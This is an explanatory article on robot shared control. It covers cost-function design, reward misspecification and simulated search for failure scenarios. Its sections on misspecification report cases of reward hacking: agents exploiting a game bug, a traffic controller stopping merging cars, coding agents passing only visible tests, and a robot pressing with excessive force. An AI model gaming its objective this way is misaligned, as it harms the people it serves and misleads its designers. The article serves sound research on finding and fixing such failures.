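# Using failure scenarios to refine robot cost functions in shared control

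## Shared control and the function the robot minimises

In shared control, a person and a robot control a machine at the same time. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, defines it as combining the person's input with the robot's own to produce the command sent to the motors at each moment. Engineers use it in powered wheelchairs, cars, forklifts and remotely operated robot arms. Much of the literature calls it "shared autonomy" instead, although Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, also use that term for a person and a robot working side by side on separate objects.

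*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) uses a simple case in which a person steers a robot arm by joystick toward one of two bottles on a table. The robot has only the bottles' positions and the joystick signal, so it estimates from the signal which bottle the person wants (goal inference) and adds its own motion toward the estimated goal.

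The person needs help because a joystick is poorly suited to controlling a robot arm. The arm's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but an ordinary joystick has only two axes. In a feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, participants therefore steered two of the six movements at a time and pressed a button to switch between three modes. The same paper cites interviews in which owners of assistive arms said they generally do not try to eat with them, because it takes too much effort. An unsteady hand also adds unintended movements. Even skilled operators struggle with millimetre-scale alignment. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to limited viewpoints, delay in the link and differences between human and robot bodies.

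The robot chooses its part of the motion by minimising, over time, a cost function whose value depends on the situation and the command. For the bottles, a very simple cost function adds a fixed amount at every moment until the hand arrives. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so the robot maximises it. Sha and colleagues, for instance, trained an assistant for threading nuts and inserting pegs with a reward that increases with success and good alignment and decreases with contact force.

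The value function is derived from the cost function and gives the lowest total cost the robot expects from a given position onward. Each bottle has its own value function, which is low near the bottle and higher farther away. If the robot were certain of the goal, it could simply move toward lower values. The joystick signal does not provide that certainty, and the two classic designs for shared control handle this uncertainty differently.

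### Policy blending

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave the older design its general form:

command = α · robot + (1 − α) · human

Here "human" is the joystick command and "robot" is the command the robot computes for the single goal it rates most likely, usually by minimising a cost such as path length. The weight α ranges from 0, where the person steers alone, to 1, where the robot has full control.

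A designer still has to choose α. Dragan and Srinivasa let it rise with the robot's confidence, which in their experiment grew as the hand approached the predicted object. Eight students steered an arm toward the farther of two objects under two rules. The timid rule capped the robot's share, while the aggressive rule handed over control once confidence passed a threshold. When the robot had the right object and that object was hard to reach, the aggressive rule was faster for every participant. When the robot had the wrong object, people lost time regaining control of the arm. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive rule is better overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases, though eight students are too few to support such an exact figure. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concluded that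 α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for teaching robots by demonstration, takes a similar approach. It increases the person's share when their command departs from the robot's or when the robot's learned policy is uncertain.

Blending can go wrong even when both parties steer well. Suppose a post stands between the hand and the bottle. The person steers left around it, the robot steers right, and α is one half. The sideways parts cancel and the arm drives into the post. Trautman pointed out that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis later found such collisions in simulation, even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly. Blending also tends to help late, because the robot assists only once it is confident in its prediction. In the feeding experiment,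 where participants positioned a fork above one of three bites of food, a blending method gave assistance only 31 percent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its confidence threshold.

The formula is still used, with neural networks in place of the planners that first supplied the robot's command. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended joystick commands with the output of a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into arm motions. On a real arm, the best blending rule succeeded in 77.4 percent of trials, against 34.5 percent for people steering alone and 8.3 percent for the network alone. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, treat the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the motion the person intends, and steer the network's output toward it while the network is still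 generating that output. Neither network has a written cost function, so a designer has no cost term to correct when the network is confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their system can fail in that case.

### Hindsight optimization

Javdani and colleagues gave up the single best guess. Their robot keeps a probability for every possible goal and picks the command with the lowest expected cost across all of them:

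choose the command a that minimises Σ p(g) · Q(a, g)

The sum runs over the goals g. The term p(g) is the current probability that the person wants g. Q(a, g) is the cost of giving command a now, plus the value function for g at the position the arm then reaches. The arm carries out both the person's command and the robot's. Unlike in blending, the robot takes the person's command into account when choosing its own.

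In an example with invented numbers, moving the hand straight ahead brings it closer to both bottles and leads to a total cost of 8 whichever bottle the person wants. Moving left leads to a cost of 7 if they want the left bottle and 11 if they want the right one. With a 60 percent probability on the left bottle, moving left has an expected cost of 0.6 · 7 + 0.4 · 11 = 8.6, so the robot goes straight ahead. At 90 percent, the expected cost of moving left falls to 7.4 and the robot turns left. The switch happens at 75 percent, but the robot already helps below that point by moving the hand closer to both bottles.

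Hindsight optimization gets its name from planning as though the true goal will become known at the next time step. Exact planning would have to account for how the robot's estimate of the goal will change with every future input, which is intractable for continuous motion. The simplification makes the calculation light enough to run 50 times a second, but it also means the robot never moves in order to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the person keeps supplying input anyway, and because earlier work suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as an oracle to query.

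The robot computes these probabilities by assuming that the person roughly minimises a cost of their own. For each goal, the likelihood of a joystick movement falls exponentially with the cost it would waste on the way there. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into updated probabilities, so a movement that would be wasteful on the way to the left bottle makes that bottle less probable. The robot counts only the person's inputs as evidence. If it also counted the motion of the arm, it would become surer of a goal merely because the arm had already moved that way.

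In their implementation, Javdani and colleagues set the robot's cost equal to the person's, so one hand-written function of the distance to a target is used both to infer the person's goal and to move the arm. This avoids the need for a second function and makes the robot move roughly as people do, but a mistake in the function can distort both the robot's estimate of the goal and its motion. Dragan and Srinivasa had kept inference and motion separate, arguing that assistance should carry out what the user wants rather than what the user commands. Their argument is strong for a person with a bad interface, whose joystick path may reflect the joystick's limitations more than how the arm ought to travel.

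### Proxy and intended objectives

In another experiment by Javdani and colleagues, ten people grasped objects using both hindsight optimization and blending. They were faster and moved the joystick less with hindsight optimization, but they felt less in control. They leaned toward preferring blending, though not to a statistically significant degree. One participant acknowledged that hindsight optimization was a little faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the harder feeding task, participants preferred hindsight optimization.

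Speed was only part of what these people wanted. The cost or reward function given to the robot is a proxy objective, which stands in for the intended objective. The intended objective is everything the designers and users want, including what nobody wrote down. For example, someone who reaches for a bottle wants it soon, but presumably also wants the glass beside it to stay upright and the robot arm to keep away from their face. A cost function that measures only the distance to the bottle leaves out both of these preferences.

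The grasping data include a small example of the gap. Participants who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's assistance. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues recomputed what the robot would have done had it known the true goal, and the person's input sometimes opposed that motion too. They took this as a sign that the cost function did not accomplish the task the way the user wanted. Yet the same user finished sooner with hindsight optimization than with blending, so a designer who measured only completion time would have recorded an improvement.

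Completion time was also an incomplete guide for the one participant with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' study. On the real arm, assistance cut his task times by 15.5 percent with no loss of success, but he reported a higher workload and ranked unassisted control first. He was an unusually experienced operator, and the authors suspect that this explains his preference, though a single case cannot settle whether it does.

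### Three ways to fail

Testers study failures by running scenarios, each of which combines one arrangement of the environment with one complete course of human behaviour. Fontaine and Nikolaidis represent a scenario as two lists of numbers, one for the positions of the bottles and one for the simulated person's deviations from a straight path. A failure scenario is one in which the robot does badly by a measure the tester chose. Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured the time the arm took to reach the person's bottle, with a cut-off at ten seconds. The tester's measure is separate from the robot's cost function, so a robot can minimise its cost function well and still do badly in the test.

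A run can go badly even when the cost function and the estimate of the goal are sound, because the robot's calculation can miss the best command. Hindsight optimization can fail this way in tasks where the robot would have to act to gather information. The blended command that drives the arm into a post is a similar case, since the system does not calculate the cost of the averaged command before the arm executes it. A designer who responds to such failures by rewriting the cost function is changing the wrong part of the system.

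In other runs the robot misinterprets the person's input. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that very noisy input could lead the robot to put more probability on the wrong bottle and move there. People may also steer in ways that the robot's model of them does not allow for. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move one joint at a time, which is a sensible way to divide up a hard task but fits poorly with a model built on short paths. If the best path to the far object runs through the near one, their predictor also cannot tell the two goals apart until the hand reaches the near one.

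Finally, the robot may succeed in minimising the wrong cost function. For example, it may identify the right bottle, take the lowest-cost path to it and knock over a glass that the function does not account for. A better planner would only find this harmful path more reliably, so the designer has to change the function.

When one function does both jobs, these causes can be hard to separate. Fontaine and Nikolaidis placed one bottle closely behind the other and saw the simulated arm stop at the nearer one. They traced this error in goal inference partly to the cost function. The recomputation by Javdani and colleagues offers a useful first check, which is to give the robot the true goal and see whether the bad behaviour remains. If it does, the fault lies in the cost function or the planning. If it disappears, goal inference was wrong, and the designer still has to check whether the cost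 function caused the error.

### The designer's loop

Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend that testers work in rounds, in which they observe the failures, use them to decide what to vary next, and test again. For a designer who wants to improve a cost function, the rounds look like this:

1. Write a cost function.
2. Search for scenarios in which the robot fails.
3. Find out whether the planning, the goal inference or the cost function caused each failure.
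4. Revise the function where it is at fault.
5. Test the revision on the old failures and on new scenarios, and go back to step 2 if it fails.
6. Guard against what the search missed, for example with a safety filter, a rule outside the cost function that changes a command just enough to keep the robot within set limits.

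## Writing the first cost function: what gets left out and why it matters

A designer who writes a cost function for the two bottles has to decide in advance what to include. Distance to a bottle is easy to include because the robot already has the positions of its hand and the bottles. Including the glass beside the bottle requires a camera and software that recognises glasses. No sensor measures comfort directly, so the designer needs a measurable substitute. Every term also needs a weight, so the designer has to decide how many seconds of delay an extra centimetre of clearance is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, attribute incomplete cost functions to limits of engineering and of human thought, since people care about more attributes of the world than anyone can list for a robot.

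Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people who write a reward by hand usually picture a certain range of behaviour and choose a reward that tracks their goal within it. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short journey times as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Outside the range the designer pictured, the reward can be badly wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a robot that drives across lava because its designer had thought only of grass and dirt.

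### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the designer's task an exact form. Their definition needs a particular agent, a set R of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a measure F, which they call fitness, that scores everything the agent did from start to finish. The best reward is the one whose resulting behaviour scores highest on average:

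r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's history when it acts on reward r in one environment, and E is the average over the environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the reward design problem and replace fitness with the true reward.

Because F scores only the behaviour, the best reward function need not resemble F. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated creature on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised thirst, and it beat every reward based on hunger alone, presumably because the creature learned by trial and error and a direct signal about water helped it learn. Fitness peaked within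 a narrow range of penalty sizes, and some rewards kept the creature's thirst quenched far more of the time but left it with low fitness.

In shared control, the set of candidate cost functions, R, might contain every weighting of time, distance and contact force. The environments would be arrangements of bottles together with the people steering the robot. A designer could find the function in R that scores best on F and still end up with a bad robot, because someone has to write F too. If F measures only completion time, the winning function can ignore the glass. That function is also best only for the tables and people the designer thought to include.

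### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted faulty rewards into three kinds, using road traffic as their example.

A reward has the wrong weights when it includes everything that matters but in the wrong proportions. A traffic planner who wants short commutes and low carbon emissions might penalise hard acceleration too lightly. A robot arm's cost function might count both the time to reach the bottle and the force on anything the arm touches, but give force so little weight that shoving a glass aside adds less to the total than going around it.

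A designer who starts with the wrong concept will measure the wrong quantity. For example, average vehicle speed can increase without commutes getting shorter, even though the two goals sound equivalent. In shared control, a designer who wants to reduce the user's effort might measure how much the joystick moves. In the grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people moved the joystick less under hindsight optimization but felt less in control. Someone who has given up resisting the robot also moves the joystick less, so the measure cannot distinguish resignation from satisfaction.

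Wrong scope means measuring the right thing in too small an area or for too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on highways can push congestion onto local streets. A cost function that checks only the robot's hand might keep it well away from the person's face but let the elbow swing past their ear.

These categories overlap. Pan and colleagues built a pandemic-policy reward that ignored political cost and classified the error as a wrong concept, though one could equally say that political cost had a weight of zero. The labels are useful mainly because they suggest different repairs: changing a weight, replacing a quantity, or checking more of the arm.

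Some failures need a fix outside the cost function. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the agent's training environment, and Pan and colleagues found such a gap in the Atari game Riverraid.

Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game kept running, so they earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the usual remedy is to fix the bug or enforce the missing constraint, although the boundary between the two categories is fuzzy. If a simulated arm reaches the bottle by passing through a table leg, the designer should correct the simulator and leave the cost function alone.

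### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored the resulting behaviour by the true reward. Five of the nine faulty rewards led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, along with a visible change in behaviour.

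The clearest case is cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy favoured high average speed. Smaller networks let the controlled car merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people on the ramp were stuck there. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this behaviour.

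Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases where harm occurred, so a good correlation in early tests is only weak evidence that a proxy is safe. One of the four proxies classed as harmless, a Riverraid reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly, did no harm as the networks grew but lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer.

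Later work has both confirmed and limited these findings. Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the simulations and found harm in each. In traffic, where scores closer to zero are better, a model of ordinary human driving scored −2.28 thousand, while a network trained on average speed scored −57.38 thousand. In the insulin simulation, they swapped the roles of the two rewards. Pan and colleagues had treated cost as the true reward and health as the proxy, to represent a patient who cannot afford much insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward and used a proxy that put weight on saving money. Both pairs produced harm, and which reward counts as the proxy depends on whose objective the designer means to serve.

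Researchers had already picked out all of these cases as examples of failure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a base rate by drawing pairs of rewards at random in small artificial worlds. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, optimising the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward. Designers do not choose rewards at random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a real cost function fails, but it shows that harm is neither rare nor inevitable.

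Karwowski and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation for sudden changes. They describe each possible behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each state. Together, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward is a direction in that space, and the corner farthest in that direction is an optimal behaviour. Two rewards that point in nearly the same direction usually have the same best corner. Once the angle between them passes a critical size, the proxy has a different best corner, and the behaviour jumps to it.

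Some evidence limits the claim that greater capability makes things worse. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 30 tasks with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

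The results probably differ because the agents had different information. A programming agent receives a written specification as well as the tests, so a stronger model can infer more of what the user meant. A robot that minimises distance to a bottle is given only that distance, so a better planner will find lower-cost paths but still have no information about the glass. The older results are therefore a better guide to hand-written cost functions.

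### Why optimising an incomplete proxy can do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when an omission is bound to do harm, whatever method the robot uses to optimise. Their model rests on the following assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and the person always prefers more of each.
- The proxy rises with some of these attributes and omits at least one.
- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute far enough means lowering another.
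- The robot pushes the proxy as high as the world allows, and nobody changes the proxy in the meantime.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which an omitted attribute reaching its minimum value is a disaster. For any level of wellbeing, however low, optimisation leaves the person at or below that level if the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason, because each further gain in the proxy is worth less and takes more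 to achieve.

An example with invented numbers shows the pattern for a robot arm. Let v be the arm's speed toward the bottle and c its clearance from the person. The fastest routes run close to the person, so v + c can be at most 10. The person likes speed but minds each further loss of clearance more than the last, so the intended objective is v − 16/c, while the proxy contains only v.

| Speed v (the proxy) | Clearance c | Intended objective, v − 16/c |
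|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | −7 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | −22.5 |

The proxy and the intended objective rise together up to a speed of 6, so a designer who tested only that range would conclude that speed was a good measure. Above 6, the intended objective falls as speed increases. The final loss depends on how close the arm can get.

### Updating the proxy during use

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so increases the proxy.

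With an efficient robot, the person can choose each new proxy from the attributes where a small improvement is currently worth the most relative to the resources it uses. In the example, an extra unit of speed is always worth 1. At clearance c, an extra unit of clearance is worth roughly 16/c², which is 0.25 at a clearance of 8 and 4 at a clearance of 2. Speed is therefore the right proxy until clearance falls to 4, where the two values are equal. Below that, the person should switch to clearance.

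This procedure guarantees improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the person's reaction time. A robot that speeds up from 2 to 9 between two updates has already passed the best point. The person must also notice what the proxy omits, and the robot must not interfere with the update.

### Which assumptions hold for a robot arm

A real arm's cost function is certainly incomplete. Speed and clearance conflict in some tasks but not in others. On an open table, the fastest route may also be the one farthest from the person, so minimising time alone does no harm. When the robot feeds someone, it has to come close to the face, and the conflict is much harder to avoid.

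Limits on speed and force rule out the theorem's unbounded physical losses, but the kind of limit matters. In the example, requiring a clearance of at least 2 keeps the intended value at 0, no worse than at the start. A speed limit of 6 removes any gain from coming closer than 4, but nothing in the proxy keeps the arm at that distance. A route with speed 6 and clearance 1 has the same proxy value as the best route but an intended value of −10. The robot could take either route, depending on how its planner breaks ties, so the designer cannot assume efficiency.

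There is also a statistical reason to expect limits to help. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models a proxy as the goal plus an error.

In this 2024 paper's model, normally distributed errors do little harm. But if very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest proxy scores come with worse outcomes. Limits on speed and force cut off the largest physical errors, but they do less to prevent a slow, gentle hand from tipping over a glass.

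*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated assistive robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch from a reward written by a language model. The robot earned at least 75 percent of the simulator's reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A force limit would have prevented that particular injury, regardless of what the reward left out.

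The assumption that nobody changes the proxy can hold in shared control even though the person steers the whole time. In hindsight optimization, joystick input changes only the probability of each goal. The person can use it to show the robot that they want the other bottle, but not to raise the cost of passing close to the face. If they push the arm away, the robot still computes its next command from the same costs. Unless the robot can learn its costs from such corrections, the designer has to update them.

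### Effort, comfort and authority

The cost functions described so far include terms such as distance, alignment and contact force. None of these measures how hard the person has to work, whether the arm's motion alarms them, or whether the arm goes where they steer it.

Users care about these things, and some people in the earlier experiments preferred a slower method that left them more in control. Authority is especially hard to express in a cost function because more of it is not always better. In the harder feeding task, people preferred the method that helped more. A single weight on authority would therefore suit some people and tasks and be wrong for others. The theorem also assumes that people always want more of every attribute, which does not fit authority well.

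The person also reacts to the robot. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the human drivers followed a fixed formula, but someone who uses an assistive arm every day learns how it moves. They may steer earlier, push harder, or stop steering and let the arm move on its own. If a designer tunes the cost function on recordings of people using the old robot, the new robot may change the behaviour the function was tuned for.

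Small changes can also add up. In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a controller could give only slightly less insulin than a safe one at each step and still bring glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a slight pull toward the wrong bottle is barely noticeable at any one moment, but countering it throughout a meal may exhaust a person.

### When a simple function is good enough

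Keeping the function simple can be reasonable. A cost based on distance is quick to compute, and an engineer can read it and predict roughly what the arm will do. Every added term brings another weight that could be set wrong. A closer match to the goal also does not always make a better reward. A signal that only marks success or failure may match the intended objective well but give a learning robot too little to learn from. The thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found is a useful reward that differs from the designer's own measure.

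The experiments give this view some support. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew, and about four in five of Karwowski and colleagues' random pairs showed no decline. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a proxy could be useful even in a simulation where unrestricted optimisation had been disastrous. When they penalised the traffic controller for reaching situations that were rare under ordinary driving, its best score was −1,150, better than the human driving model's −2,280.

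Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. They are mainly concerned with AI far more capable than people. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, are benign, and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

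A simple cost function is a reasonable choice for a slow arm with limited force that works at a fixed table with a few trained users. It is harder to justify for an arm in someone's home, where the furniture moves and the user may tire or steer in ways the designer never saw. In either setting, the designer can test whether the function is good enough by stating the range of use, such as where the bottles may stand and how far a person's steering may stray, and then looking for failures within that range.

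## Searching for failure scenarios in simulation

A user study covers only a few people and a few arrangements of objects, so it can easily miss failures that need an unusual combination of the two. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a person and a robot arm that steam vegetables together. The person empties the boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. They do this well throughout a study. Later, in a home where the stove is far from the sink, the person forgets to empty the pot. The arm stretches toward the stove, reaches the limit of what its motors can hold and drops the pot of boiling water. Either the full pot or the long reach alone might have caused no trouble.

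In simulation, a tester can try thousands of such combinations without the risk of scalding anyone. The tester describes the environment and the simulated person with numbers, chooses a measure of failure and the features over which the failures should vary, runs a search, and replays the failures it found. Each choice made before the search limits which failures it can find.

### Describing scenarios and measuring failure

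Fontaine and Nikolaidis placed two or three bottles within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres on a table. Their simulated person steers toward one bottle through five waypoints, which are evenly spaced along a straight line until the search shifts each one sideways by up to 5 centimetres. With two bottles, the bottles' four coordinates and the five waypoint shifts make up a scenario of nine numbers. The joystick command points to the next waypoint and weakens as the hand gets closer to it. This imitates people in pilot studies, who pushed hard to correct the robot and eased off when it took over.

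The simulated person never changes their mind or lets go of the joystick, and the simulated table has no glass on it. The search therefore cannot find a failure that depends on any of these, however long it runs.

The measure of failure is completion time, with a ten-second limit. It does not include force on the user, so an arm that scrapes someone's cheek and arrives in four seconds counts as a success. Because of the time limit, an arm that would have arrived after eleven seconds also gets the same score as one that would never have arrived. Fontaine and Nikolaidis mention the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle as another possible measure.

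They used three features, two at a time:

- The distance between the bottle the person wants and the nearest other bottle.
- The variation in the person's steering, √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where each d is the sideways shift of one waypoint. It is zero for a straight line and about 11 centimetres at most.
- The person's rationality, a number β that describes how directly they steer. At zero they push at random, and at high values they head almost straight for the bottle. The program estimates β from the joystick commands with Bayes' rule.

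A poor choice of features can hide a pattern even when the search finds the failures. In some failures, for example, one bottle was closely behind the other, but neither axis of the grid measured alignment, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis noticed this only when they replayed the runs. They suggest alignment as a feature for the next round of testing.

Replaying also separates faults in the robot from faults in the simulator. In a later experiment with an obstacle, Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced a few collisions to delays in how the simulator delivered commands.

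### MAP-Elites on a small grid

A quality diversity search keeps the worst failure found for each combination of features. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used, stores these scenarios in an archive, a grid with one axis for each feature. It works as follows:

1. Generate some scenarios at random and simulate them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis started with 100.
2. Calculate each scenario's features to find its cell in the grid.
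3. Store the scenario if the cell is empty, or if the robot did worse than in the scenario already there.
4. Pick a stored scenario at random, change its numbers slightly and simulate the result.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

The small changes in step 4 are random draws from a bell curve. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in each coordinate for the bottles and half a centimetre for the waypoints.

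Here is an example with invented times on a grid of nine cells. The first random scenario has a medium distance between the bottles and medium variation in steering. The robot takes 5 seconds, and the algorithm stores the scenario. The second scenario falls in the same cell but takes 6 seconds, so it replaces the first. A third, with the bottles far apart, takes 4 seconds and fills a new cell.

Now the algorithm picks the 6-second scenario and happens to move the bottles closer together. The robot takes 9 seconds, and the result fills another empty cell. The algorithm later picks this new scenario and happens to straighten the person's path. This time the robot runs out of time, even though the person steers well. After five simulations the archive looks like this:

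| Distance between bottles | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10 s (time-out) | 9 s | empty |
| Medium | empty | 6 s | empty |
| Far | empty | 4 s | empty |

The 6-second scenario was not a failure, but it led to one in two small steps. MAP-Elites keeps scenarios in which the robot did fairly well because some can lead to failures in this way. Researchers call those scenarios stepping stones.

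An archive's coverage is the share of its cells that contain a scenario, here four out of nine, or 44 percent. Its QD-score is the sum of the times in all the cells, here 29 seconds, so it rises when the search fills more cells or finds worse failures.

Step 3 replaces a stored scenario only if the new one is worse, and nothing can be worse than a time-out. Once a cell holds a time-out, the algorithm therefore discards every later time-out with the same features, even if the robot failed for a different reason. A finer grid or an extra feature makes this less likely.

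### Why uniform sampling covers the grid badly

Drawing every bottle position and waypoint shift uniformly from its range would be simpler, but the scenarios would then spread evenly over the nine numbers and not over the features.

Steering variation, for example, is low only if all five shifts are small at once. When each shift can be anything from −5 to 5 centimetres, the total stays below 1 centimetre in only about one scenario in 19,000, and most scenarios fall between 5 and 8 centimetres. A run of 10,000 uniform samples will more often than not contain no scenario in the lowest 1 centimetre of the axis, although that band makes up almost a tenth of the grid. Scenarios in that band would show the tester how the robot treats someone who steers well.

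In random scenarios, the distances between bottles also cluster around the average. Rationality estimates cluster at the low end instead, because a single stray waypoint makes a low estimate more likely.

MAP-Elites avoids much of this problem because it creates each new scenario by changing a stored one. It picks a rare scenario from a sparse corner of its archive as often as a common one from the middle, and a small change to the rare one may reach a neighboring empty cell.

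### What the search found with the bottles

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with uniform random search and with CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser. CMA-ES draws candidate scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution toward those in which the robot did worst. Each trial simulated 10,000 scenarios under hindsight optimization, which took about 20 minutes with 100 simulations running in parallel. The table gives the average coverage over five trials.

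| Features and number of bottles | MAP-Elites | CMA-ES | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 62.8% | 24.8% | 22.3% |
| Distance and variation, two bottles | 63.0% | 38.9% | 48.4% |
| Distance and variation, three bottles | 57.4% | 34.5% | 41.9% |

A filled cell may hold a scenario in which the robot did well, so these figures are not failure rates. Full coverage is impossible because two bottles cannot stand in the same place.

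MAP-Elites had the highest QD-scores in all three grids because it covered the most cells. In the grid of distance and rationality, dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 7.3 seconds for CMA-ES and 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites. CMA-ES found bad scenarios, but they were concentrated in a small part of the grid. In the two grids with steering variation, even random search covered more cells than CMA-ES.

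The filled grids showed the designers where the robot was reliable. It was quick when the bottles were distant and the steering was nearly straight. Unexpectedly, there was also a group of time-outs at almost zero variation, where one bottle stood behind the other. Uniform sampling would probably have missed that part of the grid.

Researchers can also use a grid to compare two designs. To compare hindsight optimization with policy blending, Fontaine and Nikolaidis put an obstacle between the arm and a single bottle, raised the time limit to 15 seconds and added a feature that recorded whether the arm hit the obstacle. They ran 20,000 scenarios for each method. Blending filled 69 percent of the grid and hindsight optimization 47 percent. Blending's higher coverage was a disadvantage, because it filled many of the collision cells, which hindsight optimization left nearly empty.

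In the cells without collisions, blending took 7.95 seconds on average and hindsight optimization took 6.70. But with hindsight optimization, when the bottle stood exactly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes swung between reaching for the bottle and backing away from the obstacle until time ran out. Each archive came from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

### Predicting outcomes before simulating them

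Reaching for a bottle takes seconds, but a task with several steps can take minutes, and simulating it 10,000 times requires a lot of computing time. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of simulations needed by training neural networks, called surrogate models, to predict a simulation's results without running it.

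The surrogate first predicts a map of where the arm will spend its time and, when the person moves around the same space, a second map for them. It then uses the maps and the numbers that describe the scenario to predict the completion time and the features. A quality diversity search fills a temporary archive with scenarios that look bad according to these predictions. The program simulates some of these scenarios, stores the true results in the real archive, retrains the surrogate on those results and repeats the cycle.

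Only 2 to 4 percent of scenarios landed in the exact cell the surrogate had predicted, and the average miss was between 6 and 12 cells. These errors did little harm because the surrogate only has to propose a varied set of candidates, and simulation results determine which ones enter the real archive.

The search could also exploit the surrogate's errors. In the shared workspace task, Bhatt and colleagues normally lowered a scenario's score when its objects lay outside the permitted areas. When they removed this penalty, the search favored impossible object positions where the surrogate's predictions were wrong, and numerical errors stopped every run that used a surrogate. The predicted time was a proxy objective, and it failed much as a faulty cost function does under a strong planner.

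With the penalty in place, Bhatt and colleagues repeated the search with two bottles. The grid had 2,500 cells and the time limit was ten seconds, so the maximum QD-score was 25,000. The best surrogate version scored 21,400, compared with 11,758 for MAP-Elites and 9,647 for random search.

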